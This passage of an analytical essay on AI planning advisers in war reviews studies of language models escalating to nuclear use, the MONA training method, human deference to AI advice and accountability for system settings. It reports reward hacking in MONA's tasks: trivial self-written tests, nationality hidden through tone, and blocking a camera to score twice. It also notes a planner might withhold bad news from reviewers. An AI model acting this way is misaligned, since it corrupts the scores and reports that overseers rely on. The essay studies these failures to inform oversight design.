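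Sonnet's reasoning gives a clue to what changed. In the English runs where victory was already certain, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where its reasoning used none. The prompt contained no moral words, so the model sometimes brings up a consideration that the written objective leaves out, as a good officer would. An apparently irrelevant instruction can affect how often it does so. The difference in launches does not prove that the moral reasoning prevented a launch, because the model produces its reasons and its decision together.

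Launching was always the best move under the rules, so a model that launched was doing what the prompt asked. For the designer of an adviser, the objective is as much a problem as the model. If a planner is told only to win, sparing people does not count toward its goal, and Touchent's results suggest that most of these models would not try to spare people unless prompted to.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare one model across different kinds of objective.

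| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended | Territory decides, up to 40 turns | Action of 450 or more in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Territory decides after 12 to 20 turns | Action of 450 or more in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses, with no score | Nuclear threat or use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers (range for all eight models) |
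| Touchent, in English | Last round, a launch wins, no retaliation | Nuclear launch in all runs |

The studies differ in many other ways, including how much the model reasoned, but this evidence makes it hard to call GPT-5.2 either restrained or aggressive. It escalated most where the prompt described a final chance to win and no later consequences.

### What a prompt can set

A prompt can name the aim, the deadline and any forbidden actions. It can also make the model discuss something it might otherwise omit. These instructions affect what models do, sometimes strongly, and take almost no effort to write. They may be enough for a draft plan that people will check.

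A prompt is much worse at setting how much one aim counts against another. "Give great weight to the town's loyalty" leaves unclear how much loyalty is worth losing to stop the bombings. A designer could put a discount factor of 0.99 or a weight of 0.375 in the prompt, but none of these experiments tested whether a model applies such numbers consistently. The weight also depends on the model. In the escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models in the benchmark differed by more than chance would explain. An armed force that replaced the model in a planning tool would therefore have to test its prompts again.

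End dates need particular care because a model might ignore what happens after them. The commander's intent in the invented case ran only until the election, so a model might recommend a strike whose harmful effects come later. The prompt could state that the town's condition a year after the election counts equally, which would be a terminal value expressed in words.

Researchers could easily test whether this would work by running Payne's contest over minerals with one model in three versions: without a deadline, with the deadline, and with the deadline plus a statement that the state must live with its neighbours and the damage afterwards. If nuclear use fell from 40 to 20 per cent of games between two versions, about 80 games of each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. The researchers would also need to record whether the state kept the minerals, because a prompt that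 prevents nuclear war by making the model give up would be of little use to a commander.

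## Can people supply the long view while the system plans the short term?

An armed force could divide the work between people and software instead of giving the software a long-term objective. Political leaders and commanders would set a campaign's aims and the limits on how to pursue them. The system would optimise small, short tasks within those limits, and people would judge the long-term effects of its proposals. In the invented town, the system might work out how to reach the militia commander, while the officer and their superiors decided whether killing the commander was worth the anger it would cause.

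### Prediction and judgment

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) uses economics to make a similar division. It separates prediction, which fills in missing information from data, from judgment, which decides what each outcome is worth. Working out whether the man in the courtyard is the commander is prediction, but someone must also judge how many weeks without bombings would justify losing the elders' talks. When a good gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, as with bread and butter. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armed forces to need more human judgment.

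They call defining the utility function (here, the objective function) "the consummate act of judgment." A commander does this by stating what a mission should achieve and what it must not do. How much of the remaining work a machine can take over depends on the data and on how hard the judgment is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
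| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

Choosing an aircraft with enough fuel to reach the town belongs in the top left cell. The top right cell is dangerous because the software is given a precise goal but poor information. At Minab, the database listed a school as a military facility, although nobody needed to debate whether a school was a legitimate target. The effect of a strike on the elders' talks belongs in the bottom right cell, where there is little data and people disagree about what matters.

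If a commander can say in advance what to do in every case, one judgment can govern thousands of decisions, and authority moves up to whoever made that judgment. If cases vary too much for that, people close to the fighting have to judge each one, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that even junior soldiers will need to understand local politics.

Their essay was published before language models could draft military plans. These models produce a plan even when the prompt leaves out a value, so armed forces now have to enforce the division of labor themselves.

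Taking the long view also means predicting how the town will react to a strike and then judging how much that reaction matters. Goldfarb and Lindsay assign the judgment to people, but their argument is no reason to keep software out of the prediction. If an AI system forecasts the town's reaction better than the staff do, the commander should use its forecast.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

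Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, present a training method that closely resembles this proposal. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and myopic means short-sighted. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each training update makes an action more or less likely according to the discounted sum of all the rewards from then on. Under MONA, the update for an action uses only

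r₀ + A₀

where r₀ is the immediate reward and A₀ is the approval, a score for how useful a reviewer expects the action to be later on. Later rewards still arrive, but they train only the later actions. This amounts to setting the discount factor to 0 and letting the reviewer supply all the foresight.

Suppose the planner in the invented town earns 10 points for killing the commander and none for anything else. Reviewers add their estimate of each action's likely consequences.

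| Action tonight | Reward | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike the house | 10 | −15 | −5 |
| Keep watching | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move a drone to cover the road out of town | 0 | +3 | +3 |

A short-sighted planner trained without human approval would strike the house. Adding approval to its training teaches it to move the drone, even though moving earns no reward tonight and the planner gets no credit for a strike on the road tomorrow. The people giving approval can also consider harm to the townspeople and the allied patrol, which the reward leaves out.

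Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to stop systems from learning plans in which an early step corrupts the scoring of a later one. Suppose the planner writes a summary of the town on Monday and earns 10 points on Tuesday if the officer approves a strike. A complete summary scores 1 point and leads to approval 30 per cent of the time. A summary that omits the talks scores 0.5 and leads to approval 80 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training without discounting, the complete summary is worth an average of 4 points and the misleading one 8.5, so the planner learns to mislead. Under MONA they are worth 1 and 0.5, so it learns to write the complete summary. If the reviewers failed to notice the omission, the two summaries would score the same, and training would neither reward nor punish leaving out the talks.

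The researchers tested the method on three small tasks:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned points for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its training score was high, but its programs did badly on hidden tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower training score and did better on the hidden tests.
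- **Judging loans.** A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from its own text. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer, while cash flow agreed with it 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, and described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions.
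- **Pushing boxes.** A program had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. By blocking the camera, it could push in a second box and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original team's data that a neural network cheated 91.5 per cent of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA.

Reviewers have to score an action on what they expect from it, before seeing its results. In the loan task, the hidden signals returned when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how a fixed copy of the model went on to decide each case. An army that raised a strike's score because the town happened to stay quiet would be moving back towards ordinary training. But reviewers also discover their mistakes from results, so an army would have to use results to teach its reviewers but not to grade each recommendation.

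The method can reduce performance. MONA finds the best possible plan if the approval is perfect, but a plan gets no credit for later benefits that reviewers can't foresee. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have taught AlphaGo that move. A general might accept this loss more readily than a Go player, because a war can't be scored as accurately as a game of Go.

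Heath replaced the perfect approval in the box task with a model that had learned to imitate it. In the best run, the program never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. Heath's runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, so the program may have needed more training. None of these experiments involved a military task, and Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for early 2025 systems.

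### Passing aims down the chain of command

Armed forces already divide objectives by level. A Modern War Institute article attributes the coalition's rapid dismantling of Iraq's command network in 1991 to a shared understanding among leaders and staffs, which let units act without constant coordination. Software has only what people write into its task, so people at each level have to spell out what a well-briefed officer would already know.

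| | From the government to the commander | From the commander to the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Subgoal** | Keep the town on the local government's side until the election | Keep the supply road open this week |
| **Limit** | No permanent occupation | No strikes near the market |
| **Condition for stopping** | The local government asks the troops to leave | The elders suspend the talks |

A stopping condition ends the whole task, whereas a limit only rules out particular actions. It applies even if the system has broken no limit and is close to its subgoal. The condition can depend on early evidence, for example by suspending strikes if attacks rise in the six weeks after a strike. People should decide whether it has been met, because a planner that looks further ahead could score higher by keeping bad news from them.

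A force can achieve every subgoal it assigns to the system and still lose the campaign. Suppose success requires an open road, safe polling stations, the removal of the militia's leaders and the continued support of the elders, but the commander assigns only the first three to the system. With moderate methods, the force has a 90 per cent chance of achieving each assigned subgoal and an 80 per cent chance of keeping the elders' support. If these outcomes are independent, the campaign succeeds 58 per cent of the time. Checkpoints and night raids would raise the chance of achieving each assigned subgoal to 99 per cent but cut the chance of keeping the elders' support to 30 per cent, so the campaign would succeed only 29 per cent of the time.

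Adding the elders' support as a fourth subgoal would help if someone could measure it from week to week. Subgoals also go out of date. If the army's convoys switch to the river, keeping the road open no longer helps, but the system will keep doing it until someone changes the task.

### Reviewers who can't forecast

Approval adds foresight only if the reviewers have some, and people are poor at predicting political change years ahead. If the reviewers wrongly expected the town to calm down quickly and put the harm at 5 points instead of 15, striking the house would score +5 and rank first. In the box task, Farquhar and colleagues found that approval could work even when it was quite inaccurate. But the errors they added were random, and officers who attended the same schools and read the same reports are likely to make the same mistakes.

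The alternative, a planner trained on long-term results in a simulator, also relies on a forecast, and it will favour some plans only because the simulator's model of politics is wrong. Reviewers can ask why a plan should work and refuse to approve it if the answer makes no sense.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that reviewers can also consult a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on future events. But good forecasters may predict a high score without explaining that the system will get it by cheating. In the loan task, traders who spotted the hidden signals could correctly predict that the model would do well, and the reviewers would then approve the summaries containing those signals.

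Reviewers who don't know how the town would react can at least favour choices they can reverse. Watching the house tonight still allows a strike on the road tomorrow, but a strike on the house can't be undone. Waiting is also risky, because the commander may escape and order another bombing.

### Approval in 86 seconds

People may approve whatever the machine suggests, especially when short of time. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and 702 young people from nine countries who had some university education. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

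In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates, adjusted for differences between the groups, were about 8 and 18 per cent. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the cadets' better results, though they can't prove it.

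They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure probably overstates people's distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which many participants would already have given the right answer and had nothing to change. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, close to the 524 expected if the count included every easier round with AI advice.

Judging the advice was easier in the experiment than it would be in a war. Participants could check the aircraft against a guide, but an officer has no guide to a town's future. The advice was also wrong about half the time, which gave people good reason to doubt it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more such errors when automation is consistently accurate. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was thoroughly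 tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6), although the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

The study also could not measure what happens when a system fails to give a warning. Officials described that mistake after Minab, where staff had expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

Deference can also be official policy. Kahn and colleagues think that Israel's use in Gaza of Lavender, a system that proposed targets, reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to check the targets were probably wrong. If commanders order staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, training individual officers to be sceptical will not solve the problem.

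The war with Iran shows the pressure on reviewers. According to CSIS, the 1,000 targets struck on the first day were ten times what was possible before Maven. One officer reviewing them all in turn would have had 86 seconds for each, though Central Command presumably had many reviewers. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike, but public accounts don't establish how long they spent on each target or how often they rejected one. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear how far the campaign relied on Maven at all.

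Software can also narrow the options before anyone reviews them. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, imagines a commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights a single building. The commander can still refuse, but may never learn which options the software discarded.

Some writers would remove the person from this step. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision, and that adversaries are moving faster. This argument is serious when the task is intercepting missiles, where seconds matter and the aim is clear, but much weaker in the case of the militia commander, who will stay in the house until morning.

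People can do much of the approving in advance, before time is short. Under MONA, reviewers score plans during training, so they could spend weeks on one plan, and the trained system could then respond in seconds. However, CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail when conditions differ from their training data, and a new town may differ in ways that no reviewer considered. Staff could therefore handle familiar, reversible tasks quickly and send unfamiliar or irreversible ones to a commander who has time to think.

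*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that people should accept an AI's advice by default only where it has proved reliable, and that a person should settle conflicts and exceptions. An army can check an AI's fuel estimates against thousands of flights, but it has no such record for predictions about what a town will be like three years after a strike.

An army could also measure how carefully its staff review the system's recommendations by planting known errors in them during exercises. If officers approved 20 of 50 faulty strikes, their approval would be a weak safeguard, even if the rules required human control.

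### Harm that adds up

People who carefully approve each action may still miss the combined effect. Suppose a town will turn to the militia once its goodwill has fallen by 10 points, and the rules allow any strike that lowers goodwill by no more than 1 point. Four units each carry out three strikes, and each strike lowers goodwill by 1 point. Every strike is within the rules, but together they lower goodwill by 12 points, and the town turns to the militia.

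MONA does not prevent this. It removes the incentive to plan a harmful sequence of actions, but steps that each look harmless can still add up to harm by accident. Units run entirely by people would have the same problem, though software that finds more permitted strikes would bring the town to its limit sooner.

The commander could keep a shared account of the town's goodwill and review it after units have used the first 5 points. If units draw on the account first come, first served, each has a reason to strike before the others use it up. The commander can avoid this by giving each unit a share or by comparing all the proposed strikes at once. The account also depends on estimates of harm, which the staff should check against later attacks and what the townspeople tell them.

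Someone also has to approve the attack as a whole. According to the officials' account of Minab, the order for an overwhelming opening assault had already limited how well anyone could check a single building by the time the first target reached a reviewer.

### The people who write the numbers

Commanders give their aims in words, and other people turn those words into software. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) distinguishes the developers who build an AI system, the users who rely on it, and the integrators who fit it into an organisation and explain each group's needs to the other. The paper is about systems that advise governments on whether to go to war, but a targeting system needs the same work.

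They compare this with integrating codes and ciphers. Users of a cipher know they want to send secret messages, and the cipher has failed if the enemy reads them. Users of AI advice on war often can't specify what they want beyond good advice, and nobody can know what would have happened if the government had decided differently. The integrators have to fill in what users leave unsaid, with little feedback on whether they got it right.

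Suppose the commander orders the staff not to endanger the talks "without good reason". One engineer might reasonably deduct 8 points for a collapse of the talks, and another 12. If a successful strike earns 10 points but is certain to make the talks collapse, the first engineer's system recommends the strike and the second's recommends waiting. A commander who sees only the recommendation won't know that an engineer's choice of number decided it. Engineers make similar choices when they set a discount factor, list the available actions or decide what the system should do if no option meets its limits.

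These choices have more effect when intent is built into software. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that asking for human approval just before a strike is too late. They propose encoding the commander's intent beforehand as constraints and weights, and they accept that this would shift authority towards the people who design and calibrate the system. They don't report any test of the idea. If it worked as described, an engineer who adjusted a weight could affect more strikes than an officer who approved them one by one.

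The engineers could turn the disputed number back into a question that the commander can answer without knowing any mathematics. In the example, the recommendation changes when the penalty passes 10, so they need to ask whether losing the talks would be worse than letting the militia commander live. A real system may have hundreds of settings, so the staff would use a sensitivity analysis to find the ones that change the advice. They would also have to test combinations, because two settings may matter only when both change, and 200 settings form 19,900 pairs.

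Goldfarb and Lindsay also foresee that as more people contribute to a decision, "everyone is responsible, and no one is." A written record of who chose each setting would help with this problem. After Minab, Palantir denied that spotting flaws in the data was its job. A contract or an order could have assigned that check to a named person before the war began.
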